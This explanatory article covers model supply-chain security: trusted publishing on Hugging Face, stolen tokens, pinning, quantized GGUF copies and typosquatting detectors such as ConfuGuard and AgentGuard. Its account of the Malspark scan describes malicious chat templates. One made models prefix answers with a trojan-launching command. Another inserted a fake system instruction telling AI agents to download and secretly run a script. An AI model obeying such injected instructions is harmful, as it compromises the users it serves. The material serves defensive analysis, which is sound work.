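Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing on 8 June 2026 (Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026)). Suppose DentalAI builds toothfAIry on GitHub. An employee first tells the hub which GitHub repository may publish the model, and preferably also which branch and which workflow file. None of this is secret, as Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains for the earlier version on PyPI. After that, each upload works as follows:

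1. GitHub gives the build job a signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow it comes from.
2. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face.
3. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the details with DentalAI's settings. They must match exactly.
4. Hugging Face returns a token that can write to toothfAIry and nothing else, and that expires after an hour.

A compromised scanner has no permanent token to steal. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* says that these uploads also appear under a special system user, with a reference to their origin. If every earlier version of toothfAIry came from that user and the latest came from an employee's account, the clinic would have a reason to ask why.

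Hugging Face users can restrict a "fine-grained" token to a single model, which limits the damage if the token leaks. Two-factor login protects an account whose password has been stolen, but a phishing site can pass on the code from a phone as quickly as the victim types it. PyPI therefore recommends hardware keys, which check the site's real address and won't work on a fake site.

Applied to the incidents, they would have done the following:

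| Step in the attack | Trusted publishing | A narrower token | Two-factor login |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultralytics: the official build used a poisoned cache | No, it was already in use | No | No |
| Ultralytics: the attacker uploaded with an old token | Only if the project had also revoked the token | No, the attacker only needed to upload | No |
| LiteLLM, March: the attackers stole a PyPI token through Trivy | Probably | No, for the same reason | No |
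| LiteLLM, October: the attacker took an owner's token from the agent platform | No | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM, October: the official pipeline published the malware | No, it was the trusted publisher | Yes, if no stolen token could change the pipeline | No |
| Hugging Face, 2023: people left tokens in public code | Only for automated uploads | It would have protected the organizations' models | No |

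These incidents didn't involve anyone logging in with a stolen password, so the last column doesn't show that two-factor login is ineffective. A program that presents a token skips the login page. In October, the attacker's GitHub tokens also bypassed the extra confirmation that GitHub asks owners for before sensitive changes. Two-factor login is the main defence against phishing, and it would have stopped the password reset that gave the attacker control of ctx.

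The outcome in March would have depended on how the build was arranged. If Trivy ran in a separate job that could not request an identity statement, it would have had no credentials to publish with. If it ran in the publishing job, it could have requested a short-lived token and used it immediately, but the attackers would have had to act during a build rather than at a time of their choosing.

The table doesn't include the easiest measure, revoking old tokens. That would have prevented the second Ultralytics wave, and revoking the exposed master key in May would have kept the October attacker out of the agent platform.

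### What Hugging Face offers today

Most of these protections are available on the hub, but an organization has to pay to make its members use them:

| Protection | Available to |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-grained tokens | Every user |
| Two-factor login | Every user |
| Revoking a leaked token found in public | Anyone |
| Trusted publishing | Anyone who can write to the repository |
| Requiring two-factor login of all members | Organizations on Team and Enterprise plans |
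| Accepting only fine-grained tokens, or only approved ones | Organizations on Team and Enterprise plans |
| Cutting off one member's token from the organization | Organizations on Enterprise plans |

Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* says that an organization accepts any member's ordinary write token by default. *Advanced Security*, also from Hugging Face, describes how an organization can require two-factor login. A small research group with a popular model may have no budget for the paid plans that include these controls, so it has to trust every member to choose the right settings. Large companies can afford the plans, but Lasso's findings also included research groups.

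Trusted publishing on the hub also has weak points. Hugging Face doesn't say that setting it up disables existing tokens, so a developer who switches without revoking the old ones risks repeating Ultralytics' mistake. Anyone with write permission can manage the list of trusted publishers, so an intruder in a member's account could presumably add their own publisher and keep uploading after the member changed the password, unless somebody checked the list.

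The settings in Hugging Face's example also identify the GitHub repository by name. If DentalAI kept its Hugging Face account but gave up its GitHub account, a stranger might register the GitHub name, recreate the repository and publish to the real toothfAIry. Hugging Face could prevent this by also checking GitHub's permanent number for the account or repository. Its documentation doesn't mention such a check, so a developer who leaves GitHub should remove the publisher first.

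For trusted publishers set up since 3 September 2026, npm, the JavaScript registry, by default lets the build system stage a release, which a maintainer must approve before it goes live. LiteLLM's October release also needed approval, but on GitHub, where the attacker already had an owner's access. Approval on the registry would have required another stolen login. Hugging Face doesn't describe a similar step for models. It would suit many model developers, since most publish new weights far less often than LiteLLM publishes code.

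### Why pinning still works

Users can't fix DentalAI's build system, but they can avoid loading its newest files automatically. A clinic that pinned toothfAIry to a full commit hash before the break-in would keep loading the good version, even if it never learned of the attack.

The March attack on LiteLLM gives a rough measure of how much pinning helps. People normally install the package 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would have been roughly 260,000 installations while the malicious versions were online, but PyPI recorded 119,000 downloads of those versions. Assuming average traffic that day, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the latest version. The rest avoided the malware because they were pinned. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the official container image was also unaffected because its dependencies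 were pinned.

The ctx attack showed why a pin on a Python package should include the file's hash. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions.

Pinning can't protect someone who chooses a version during an attack, so PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have outlasted each of the LiteLLM attacks, which PyPI and LiteLLM ended within hours. But a cooldown also delays security fixes, which users may need to let through by hand. Users who install new releases early also help discover attacks. PyPI received 13 reports from worried users in March, and ordinary users exposed the Ultralytics miner. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend on the companies that scan new uploads.

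The usual tools for downloading models don't seem to have a cooldown, but the clinic can apply one itself by waiting before it changes its pinned hash. It should count the wait from the day it first saw the commit, because git lets the person who makes a commit choose its date.

A few days would be enough to catch ordinary malware, but perhaps not altered weights, which could go unnoticed for months. The clinic has to rely on testing to catch those. Before moving the pin, it could run the old and new versions on the same X-rays with known cavities and look into any cavities that only the old version finds.

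## Who makes the copies of official models that people run?

Careful users who find the developer's real account often find that the model is too big to run. They can't follow the advice to trust only the developer's account, so they usually download a smaller copy from somebody else's.

### Why the official files don't fit

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 26 billion weights, so it needs about 52 GB of memory. A good gaming graphics card has 16 to 32 GB. Many official models are far larger. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked 15 notable releases in June and July, the largest of which had 952 billion weights. According to 华尔街见闻, the largest Chinese open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each.

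A quantizer makes the model smaller by rounding its weights. One of the simplest methods used in GGUF files works like this:

1. Divide the weights into blocks of 32.
2. Choose a scale for each block, based on its largest weight.
3. Divide each weight by the scale and round the result to a whole number from -8 to 7, which fits in four bits.
4. Store the 32 small numbers and the 16-bit scale.

To run the model, the program multiplies each small number by its block's scale. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and read back as 0.2. A block takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, so Inkling 2 Mini shrinks from 52 GB to about 15 GB. Its answers get slightly worse, but it fits on a good home computer.

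Many quantizers first run sample text through the model to measure which weights matter most, then round those more carefully. The result depends on the sample text, so two honest quantizers can produce different files from the same model.

Most downloads are of smaller models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million weights, small enough to run on a phone. But the average size of downloaded models rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

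### How a copy gets into Ollama or LM Studio

The quantizer downloads the official model, converts it to GGUF with free tools, compresses it to several sizes and uploads the results. The hub then helps users open them. For example, the page for Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF* has ready-made commands for llama.cpp and Docker, and links that open the copy in LM Studio or Jan, two desktop programs for running models.

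These links and commands identify the copy by its repository name. The commands add a label such as UD-Q4_K_M, which indicates how the file is compressed but could be mistaken for a version. None of them includes a commit hash, so the program gets whatever file the account currently offers.

Ollama, another popular program for running models locally, also has its own library, where the best-known models have short names with no account name in front. These names can mislead people even without an attacker. In early 2025, users who asked Ollama for deepseek-r1 got, by default, a seven-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, while R1 itself has 671 billion weights.

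### The main distributors

Four of the nine people who wrote *Economies of Open Intelligence* work at Hugging Face, and the study used internal records that count each user at most once a day. These are better than the public totals, which include repeat requests. The table shows selected accounts' shares of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025:

| Account | What it publishes | Share of downloads |
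| --- | --- | --- |
| lmstudio-community | Copies for LM Studio | 16.4% |
| deepseek-ai | DeepSeek's own models | 9.6% |
| comfy | Repackaged files for ComfyUI, an image-generation program | 5.4% |
| Qwen | Alibaba's own models | 4.6% |
| mlx-community | Copies for Apple computers | 2.6% |

The three accounts that repackage other people's models had nearly a quarter of the downloads. LM Studio's account alone had more downloads than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. An attacker who stole a token with write access to it could reach more people than by hijacking either developer's account.

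Three other well-known distributors are Unsloth, a company that also makes training software, and the individual quantizers bartowski and mradermacher. None was in the study's top ten, so each had less than 2.2%, the tenth account's share. The ranking understates bartowski's influence, because many pages in LM Studio's account credit bartowski with the conversion. In December 2025, AI World also named bartowski among the creators of heavily used models.

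Newer shares don't seem to be available, but Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third among the sources of models that other people build on, behind Qwen and Google. A mistake in one of Unsloth's copies, or a break-in at its account, could therefore spread to repositories whose users have never heard of Unsloth.

### Why an honest copy looks like a fake

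A genuine copy of Inkling 2 Mini has the developer's model name under someone else's account. So do impostors' repositories, such as the anthfu account's fake GGUF copies.

Comparing hashes with the original doesn't help users verify a quantized copy, because quantization changes nearly the whole file and even a legitimate copy won't match.

The hub shows which model a copy supposedly came from, under the label "base model". But the uploader writes this label in the model card, and the hub doesn't check it against the weights. The hub also uses the label to list quantized copies on the original model's page, so an attacker can use a false label to get their repository linked from the official one.

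The model name can be false too. In November 2026, an account called timdedid published the same file in three repositories. One repository's name mentioned Qwen3.8, but the file was a small model from the older Qwen3 generation.

### What would let a user check a copy?

The easiest solution is for developers to publish copies in the most popular sizes. Users could then follow a link from the developer's website, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) recommends. A developer could also check a volunteer's copy and publish its hash, leaving the hosting to the volunteer.

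A quantizer could instead publish a recipe that lets other people make the same file. It would need to include:

- the commit hash of the official model,
- the exact version of the conversion software,
- the compression method and its settings,
- the sample text, or the measurements made with it,
- the chat template and any other changes.

Someone else could follow the recipe and compare the resulting hash with the published one. If the software always produces the same output from the same input, a match would show that the quantizer added nothing. Only a few people would have to do this for each model, as long as they published their results. This check makes less sense for an ordinary user, because downloading all 52 GB and doing the conversion would already give them a trustworthy copy.

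Users can also compare a copy's weights with the original's, allowing for rounding. In the simple method above, a weight should normally be within half a step of its original value, which is 0.05 when the scale is 0.1. This check would catch a different model or a heavily altered one, but not an attacker who carefully chose which weights to round up and which to round down.

Even if a copy's weights are correct, its chat template can change what the model does. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* studies a properly converted model with a harmful template. A template is short and readable, so a user can compare it with the official one. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) explains that users can also avoid the copy's template, because both llama.cpp and Ollama let them supply a different one.

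### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark searched all of Hugging Face's public model repositories for malicious GGUF files and found five, according to its report by Düzgün. According to Local Model Watch, Malspark read only the beginning and end of each file in the hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories, which made up about 7% of the total and contained 2.56 petabytes of weights. It analyzed 572,184 chat templates without running them. People then checked the results by hand and removed security tests and research samples.

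The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. They came from two accounts, which passed them all off as "uncensored" models, meaning models altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

**Mir2k.** This account opened on 22 November and was responsible for 1,946 of the downloads. Its most popular model was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. "Abliterated" is another word for uncensored, and "Huihui" is the prefix that huihui-ai, a well-known publisher of such models, puts on its releases. Anyone who knew those models could have taken this one for an ordinary GGUF copy. The attack came in two stages:

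1. On 22 and 24 November, the attacker uploaded two models with normal chat templates. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp stop reading where the weights end, so the models worked normally.

2. On 26 November, the attacker replaced the templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

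Loading the model was harmless by itself, but running the command gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The program could steal passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and use the webcam. It also marked itself as critical to Windows, so stopping it would crash the machine.

Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the attacker changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. The first version looked for the model in one fixed download folder, and the second searched all of the user's folders (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026), apparently to fix a bug.

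Because the attacker added the trigger later, anyone who inspected the template during the first few days found nothing wrong. The delay also limited the attack, because people who had already downloaded the model didn't have the trigger unless they fetched the new version. Pinning the commit hash of an early version would therefore have kept the trigger out, though the hidden program would still have been on the disk.

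Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B and gemma-4-27b. Local Model Watch suggests that the attacker was preparing for future releases. That is plausible for some names, but others, such as Llama-4-Scout, belonged to models already released.

The three identical files from the **timdedid** account targeted AI agents instead of people. If a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack depended on the model obeying the instruction and the agent having permission to run the command. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

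When one distributor removes a file, others don't automatically remove their copies. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that day KIberblick found a copy of the timdedid file still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. The copy had the same hash as the Hugging Face file, so Ollama could have found it by checking its library for the published hash.

### What five out of 226,310 means

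The result is fairly good news, because one in 45,000 is a low rate. If hundreds of accounts had been distributing crudely poisoned GGUF files that day, the scan should have found more than five repositories.

The rate is probably much higher among uncensored models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub had more than 6,500 of them in July. Five in 6,500 is one in 1,300, about 35 times the overall rate. The comparison is very rough because the counts are four months apart, not every uncensored model is in GGUF format, and only two attackers were involved. But attackers have a good reason to prefer these models. The original developer doesn't publish an uncensored version, so users have no official copy to choose instead.

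The number of victims is also uncertain. The title of Malspark's report mentions more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün says in the text that these are downloads, not people. The download total was 1,502 on 26 November and rose by 926 in a day, mostly because of Mir2k. So about 1,000 of Mir2k's downloads came before the count on the 26th, and many of those files would have lacked the trigger. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers. Faisal reports a total of 2,807 on the 28th, after the findings were public.

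There are also several things the scan could not see:

- It covered one day. A malicious model that the hub had already removed, or one whose owner hadn't activated it yet, might not appear. The trailing data could have given Mir2k away before the 26th, but an attacker who relied only on a template could have waited with a completely normal file.
- It looked for malicious templates and hidden data, not for altered weights. A model that gave dangerous advice because of its training would have passed.
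- It read only the beginning and end of each file. Data can also hide among the weights. If a block's scale is zero, its 32 weights are all zero whatever small numbers the block contains, so an attacker can store anything there without changing the model. Malspark demonstrated this in the lab.
- It counted only GGUF repositories, so it says nothing about pickle files or Python scripts elsewhere on the hub.

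Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, reports a much larger number than Malspark. According to The Next Web (2026), it found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, out of more than four million examined. The two results don't contradict each other, because Protect AI counts anything that looks risky in several formats, while Malspark counted only GGUF attacks that were left after a manual check.

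Hugging Face's ordinary virus scan offers little protection for such files. KIberblick points out that it covers only files under 2 GB, and a model with nine billion weights takes about 5 GB even at 4.5 bits per weight. GGUF programs could help more by rejecting any file with extra data at the end, as the software that loads safetensors files does. That would have stopped Mir2k's method, but not timdedid's, which used only the template.

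### Is it wise to depend on volunteers?

Most people could not run large open models without independent quantizers. Hugging Face (2026) says that these quantizers now influence much of what typical users can run. They are useful partly because they handle sizes, formats and obscure models that developers don't have time for. There are also more repositories based on official models than any developer could review. Those based on Qwen models grew by about 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the report that Constellation Research quotes, and 凤凰网 put their total above 170,000 by the autumn.

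Copies also survive when a developer withdraws the original, as happened with Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some people copy models mainly to preserve them. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers models through a file-sharing network with no central owner, and verifies them with checksums. A checksum shows that a file matches the one the site listed, but not that the listed file is the developer's. Permanent copies are also a problem if the file turns out to be malicious.

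The usual example of depending too much on one person is TheBloke, the account of Tom Jobbins. In 2023 it was the standard place to get compressed language models, and Jobbins published thousands of them there. He stopped releasing new ones at the end of January 2024, without a public explanation. He had received donations and a grant from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but nobody was obliged to continue the work.

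The halt did less damage than it might have because the existing copies remained online and other quantizers, including bartowski, soon covered new releases. But users had to decide whom to trust next, based on little more than reputation. The old copies also stopped getting corrections, so a template later found to be wrong would stay wrong. Tutorials still point to TheBloke's repositories, so it's fortunate that Jobbins, like Runway, kept the account.

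LM Studio's account, today's largest distributor, belongs to the company that makes the program, so it depends less on one person's free time. Unsloth is also a company. Company ownership makes a sudden halt less likely, but it doesn't make the files easier to check, and a company can also close or lose control of an account. Published recipes would help in both cases, because another quantizer could reproduce the old copies and continue from there.

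## How well can software detect confusable names?

The simplest way for software to compare two names is to compute their edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one into the other. Turning "openai" into "0penai" takes one edit, replacing the letter o with a zero. Turning "openai" into "open-oss", the account that HiddenLayer caught spreading malware in May 2026, takes four: replacing the a with a hyphen, replacing the i with an o, and adding two s's.

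A hub that flagged every account within two edits of a famous one would catch 0penai but miss Open-OSS. Raising the limit to four would catch both, but it would also flag Alibaba's genuine account, Qwen, which is four edits from openai.

To compute the distance, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other. D(i, 0) is i, because deleting i characters leaves nothing, and D(0, j) is j for the same reason. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

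- D(i−1, j) + 1, for deleting a character
- D(i, j−1) + 1, for inserting one
- D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two current characters differ, for keeping or replacing one

To find the edit distance between openai and open-oss, a computer fills in a grid of 48 values, the last of which is the distance, 4. This takes so little computation that a hub could compare a new name with thousands of famous ones in less than a second.

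### What edit distance misses

Other methods tidy up the names before comparing them, or compare something other than spelling.

Normalization replaces characters that look alike with a single character, so that 0 becomes o, and 1 and capital I both become l. It can also remove punctuation. After this step, 0penai and openai are identical, which is stronger evidence than an edit distance of one, since many unrelated names differ by one letter. Look-alike characters need to be replaced before the name is converted to lower case. In 2019, a malicious Python package called jeIlyfish had a capital I in place of the first l in jellyfish, according to the security company Socket. A program that lowercased the name first would get jeilyfish, which doesn't match jellyfish.

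Software can also compare how names sound, which matches asinc with async, or sort the words in them, which matches nmap-python with python-nmap.

Detectors compare the meanings of names using an embedding model, which turns each name into a vector (a list of numbers) and is trained to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Most of these detectors build on FastText, which works with pieces of words and so can handle names that weren't in its training data. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

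| Lookalike | Genuine account | Edits | Best way to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0penai | openai | 1 | Normalization |
| metallama | meta-llama | 1 | Removing punctuation |
| TheBlock | TheBloke | 2 | Edit distance |
| amazon-aws | amazon | 4 | Looking for a known brand inside the name |
| Open-OSS | openai | 4 | None of these reliably |
| facebook-llama | meta-llama | 7 | Embeddings |

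An embedding might connect Open-OSS with OpenAI through gpt-oss, but nobody seems to have published a test of that pair.

### SpellBound and the catalog of tricks

An attacker gains little by imitating a package that nobody uses, so a detector can ignore most pairs of similar names. *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to JavaScript and Python packages. When a user asked for an unpopular package with a name similar to a popular one's, the tool warned the user and suggested the popular name before downloading anything.

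SpellBound raised warnings on 0.5% of installs and made installation 2.5% slower. The average JavaScript package brought in about 57 packages, counting everything it depended on, so if the warnings were spread evenly, a developer would see one for every three or four packages they asked for. People soon stop reading warnings this common.

The tool did find a real case, loadsh, whose name swaps two letters of the popular package lodash. Another 63 packages depended on loadsh. Three of their maintainers answered an email from the researchers, and all three had meant to use lodash. The package was an exact copy of an old version of lodash. It contained no malware, but its users had missed later security fixes.

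Taylor and colleagues designed SpellBound to let some attacks through. In October 2019, npm removed 25 malicious packages with names close to js-sha3, including js-sxa3. SpellBound doesn't flag js-sxa3, because h and x are far apart on the keyboard and someone looking for the SHA-3 algorithm is unlikely to remember it as "sxa3". This is sensible, since a poor imitation attracts few victims and a rule loose enough to catch it would also flag many legitimate names.

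Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) collected 1,232 documented attacks for *Beyond Typosquatting* and sorted them into 13 categories by how each name misleads. Besides typing errors, the categories include added words (dateutil and python3-dateutil), synonyms (bz2file and bzip), regional spellings (colorama and colourama), and names that use a familiar brand without imitating a particular package. A single campaign that only changed punctuation accounts for 722 of the attacks, so the collection doesn't show how common each trick is.

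Sonatype, which sells protection against malicious packages, later analyzed more than 4,300 malicious packages. Only 9% relied on misspelling alone, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype research*. The others had names that looked plausible for their registry.

Neupane and colleagues turned their categories into detection rules in a tool called Typomind and ran it on 1.8 million JavaScript package names. In an online survey, participants rated 77% of the matches from the best rules as at least potentially confusing, and 18% as highly confusing. But a confusing name is rarely an attack. According to *TypoSmart* (2025), about 0.1% of the packages reported by earlier tools were malware.

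### How ConfuGuard separates attacks from innocent neighbours

ConfuGuard, whose first version was called TypoSmart, is the best-documented detector that covers Hugging Face. In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 601 packages whose names Typomind had flagged but in which no scanner had found malware. They judged 464 (77%) harmless. They suspected that the other 137 were meant for attacks and might receive malware in a later update.

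To tell the two groups apart, ConfuGuard uses metadata, such as a package's description, maintainers and release history. It works in six steps:

1. It keeps a database of names and metadata from all the registries it covers, and updates it every week.

2. It makes a list of trusted names, meaning popular ones. On Hugging Face a model needs 1,000 downloads to get on the list, compared with 5,000 a week for packages on npm and PyPI.

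3. It computes an embedding for every name, using a version of FastText that the researchers trained further on 9.1 million package names.

4. It compares each unpopular name with the trusted ones. A name counts as similar if it is within two edits or has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. ConfuGuard keeps the two closest matches as possible targets.

5. It applies more than a dozen rules to the metadata and adds up the results into a risk score. Does the package do something different from its supposed target? Do the two share a maintainer? Is there any documentation? A language model answers the questions that require reading the description.

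6. It sends whatever still looks suspicious to human analysts.

In the 2025 tests, the metadata rules reduced the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. The final version, *ConfuGuard*, published at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, reports a reduction from 80% to 28%, which is probably the better guide. These rates cover only innocent packages whose names had already looked suspicious. The rules also wrongly cleared 53 of the 443 real attacks in the 2025 test, or 12%.

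A security company uses ConfuGuard to protect its customers. In the first three months, the company's analysts confirmed 301 attacks, of which 63 contained malware and 230 were suspected attacks in waiting. The final version reports 630 confirmed attacks. (TypoSmart said it had contributed to the removal of 3,658 packages in a single month, a figure that the later summaries don't repeat.)

One of the names it flagged on Hugging Face was TheBlock/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF. The name differs by two letters from that of TheBloke's copy, which had 92,000 downloads a month. Jiang and colleagues call the lookalike suspicious but don't say what it contained.

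ConfuGuard falsely flagged a customer's own package as a likely attack because it had a familiar-looking name and no documentation. The customer felt this damaged its reputation, and the researchers added a list of organizations for the detector to ignore.

The metadata step adds 14 seconds per package on average. At that speed, one process would need about 530 days to check Hugging Face's 3.27 million model repositories. However, only names that look suspicious need this step, and a hub could run many processes at once.

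### AgentGuard compares the files

Attackers write their own descriptions and licence fields, so metadata is easy to fake. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares a package's contents with those of its likely target.

AgentGuard first searches for the package being imitated, using both spelling and meaning. This search ranked the right target first for 66 to 84% of attacks, compared with 21 to 45% for spelling alone and 9 to 21% for meaning alone. The system then measures 18 features, including the suspect package's age and how closely its size, file list and code match the target's. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, makes the final decision.

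On a collection of documented attacks, AgentGuard found 92% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless packages. On alerts that ConfuGuard had raised in real use, AgentGuard found 64% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless packages. Li and colleagues report much worse results for ConfuGuard on the same data, but their figures for it are inconsistent. They report a precision (the share of flagged packages that were attacks) of 55% on the real alerts, while their other figures imply about 29%.

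Their most useful experiment tested what happens when attackers forge the easy metadata, such as the licence, the version number and the link to the source code. The table shows the share of attacks that different versions of the detector found before and after the forgery:

| Information the detector used | Documented attacks | Alerts from real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names and easily forged metadata | 91%, then 11% | 60%, then 41% |
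| All 18 features | 92%, then 85% | 64%, then 43% |
| All except the easily forged metadata | 92%, then 92% | 61%, then 61% |

Li and colleagues chose the version with all 18 features, which performs best when attackers don't forge any fields. For a hub that expects attackers to adapt, the version in the last row looks like the better choice. It ignores the forgeable fields, which lowers performance by at most three percentage points and prevents this kind of forgery from affecting the detector.

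AgentGuard's database covers 34 sources of software but not Hugging Face, and its code comparison wouldn't work on weights. Checking contents would still be useful there. One of the fake Qwen2 models consisted of a 10-kilobyte file and another had no weights at all, and a hub can detect both problems without evaluating the name. Size alone can't identify a fake, because a legitimate compressed copy may be less than a third the size of the original.

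### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that 300 of Hugging Face's 3.27 million model repositories are real attacks. This number is a guess, though not a wild one, since the 2025 count of squatting on the hub implied about 164 suspicious models when the hub was a third as large. Suppose also that a detector finds 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent repositories:

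- It finds 0.9 × 300 = 270 attacks.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 3,273,089 = about 32,730 innocent repositories.
- Of its roughly 33,000 alerts, 270 are right, which is 0.8%.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes 2,750 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Detecting more attacks would hardly help, because finding all 300 would raise the share of correct alerts to only 0.9%. The detector has to raise fewer false alarms, and for half its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one legitimate repository in about 12,000.

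A second filter like ConfuGuard's would help somewhat. If it let through 28% of the false alarms and missed 12% of the attacks, about 9,400 alerts would remain, of which 238 (2.5%) would be actual attacks.

ConfuGuard's results in real use were similar to those in the example. When Jiang and colleagues wrote the 2025 version of their paper, analysts had confirmed 301 threats, and another 37,266 alerts were waiting for review. The confirmed threats were 0.8% of that total, but some of the unreviewed alerts will have been attacks too, so the share of correct alerts was probably higher. Among the 1,561 packages in the dataset of analysts' decisions, the share was 19%.

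Detectors that read a package's code are not necessarily more accurate than those that check its name. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues put the false-positive rates of existing detectors for malicious Python packages at 15 to 30%. A carefully tuned detector can do far better. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues set theirs to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 Python packages over 37 days. It averaged 2.48 correct alerts and 2.18 false ones per day, so more than half were correct, and one person could review a day's alerts in a morning.

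That success came partly from the setting, where about one in 1,000 packages was a detected attack, compared with one in 11,000 repositories in the example. At the same 0.1% rate, scanning the whole hub would give about 3,500 alerts, 8% of them correct.

The workload is also easier to manage if the hub checks repositories as they arrive. It gets somewhat more than 6,000 new ones a day, including datasets and demo apps, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 65 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take less than six hours.

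### What two-part names change

On a model hub, account names and model names need to be compared separately. Jiang and colleagues found that a single embedding of the whole name made similar packages from the same owner look like imitations of each other. ConfuGuard therefore computes one embedding for the account name and another for the model name on Hugging Face. To count as confusable, two model names must be almost identical (a similarity of 0.99), but their account names only have to be close (0.9).

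Different combinations call for different conclusions:

| Account | Model name | Example | What it usually is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own | Similar to another of its models | Qwen/Qwen3-4B and Qwen/Qwen3-8B | Two sizes of one model |
| Similar to a known account | The same | TheBlock/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF | Suspicious |
| Unrelated | The same | Open-OSS/privacy-filter | An honest copy, though not in this case |
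| Unrelated | Loosely similar | MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny | An honest variant, though not in this case |

The last two rows are the difficult cases because honest quantizers also keep the famous model's name. A stranger's upload with a famous name would be odd on a software registry but is normal on a model hub.

ConfuGuard mostly ignores names in which both parts have changed. Jiang and colleagues excluded them because they thought such names were unlikely to confuse anyone and had seen no attacks that used them. The mining campaign of autumn 2026 later did use them. Including these names would create a huge number of alerts. There are more than 170,000 repositories based on Qwen models, and the campaign had 31. A rule that flagged every Qwen variant from an unknown account could be right about once in 5,500 alerts.

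So a confusable name is only a reason to look at other evidence, such as the copied model card and the added script in Open-OSS/privacy-filter. A copied model card or an added script is common among honest copies, but the two together are much rarer.

### How attackers adapt

Attackers can read these papers, and ConfuGuard's code is public, so they could run possible names through it and register one it doesn't flag.

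A similarity search can't flag a name that doesn't resemble any popular name in the same registry. As examples, SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for software supply chains, lists names that are popular in another registry and names that language models invent.

Others look harmless at first. According to SLSA, an attacker can upload a faithful copy of the target and add malware in a later update. Jiang and colleagues found that in 32 of 240 attacks on npm (13%), the malware arrived at least five days after the package. Most of these may belong to a single campaign, since TypoSmart's chart of the same data shows 28 packages whose malware arrived after exactly 13 days. In one case it arrived after 634 days. A detector that checks a repository only on its first day would miss all 32 attacks.

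Attackers can easily satisfy several of ConfuGuard's rules. One rule treats a package as legitimate if it was updated in the past 30 days or has more than five versions. Every new fake meets the first condition, and an attacker can meet the second by uploading six trivial changes, so the other rules have to outweigh this one. An attacker can also write a description intended to influence the language model that the filter uses, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

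Fake popularity is a more serious problem because it changes which names the detector checks. Once a model is on ConfuGuard's trusted list, ConfuGuard compares it only with names that have at least ten times as many downloads. The fake Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads, so the real model would have needed about 2.4 million for ConfuGuard to compare them. Analysts can remove a name from the list, but someone has to suspect it first.

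Faking a package's reputation takes little work. ReversingLabs found two packages on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, that together contained a complete set of scripts for creating lookalike packages and inflating their reputations. Account age is harder to fake, so AgentGuard relies on signals like this. But Li and colleagues concede that a patient attacker can open accounts early and let them age.

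### Where should the check run?

By checking names at registration, a hub can stop a lookalike account before it has any victims, and one check covers everything the account might later upload. But a new account has no files, model card or history, so the hub can judge only its name. That is enough to refuse a name like 0penai, which becomes identical to a famous name after normalization and which few people would choose innocently. If the hub also refused names with looser resemblances, it would block many innocent accounts.

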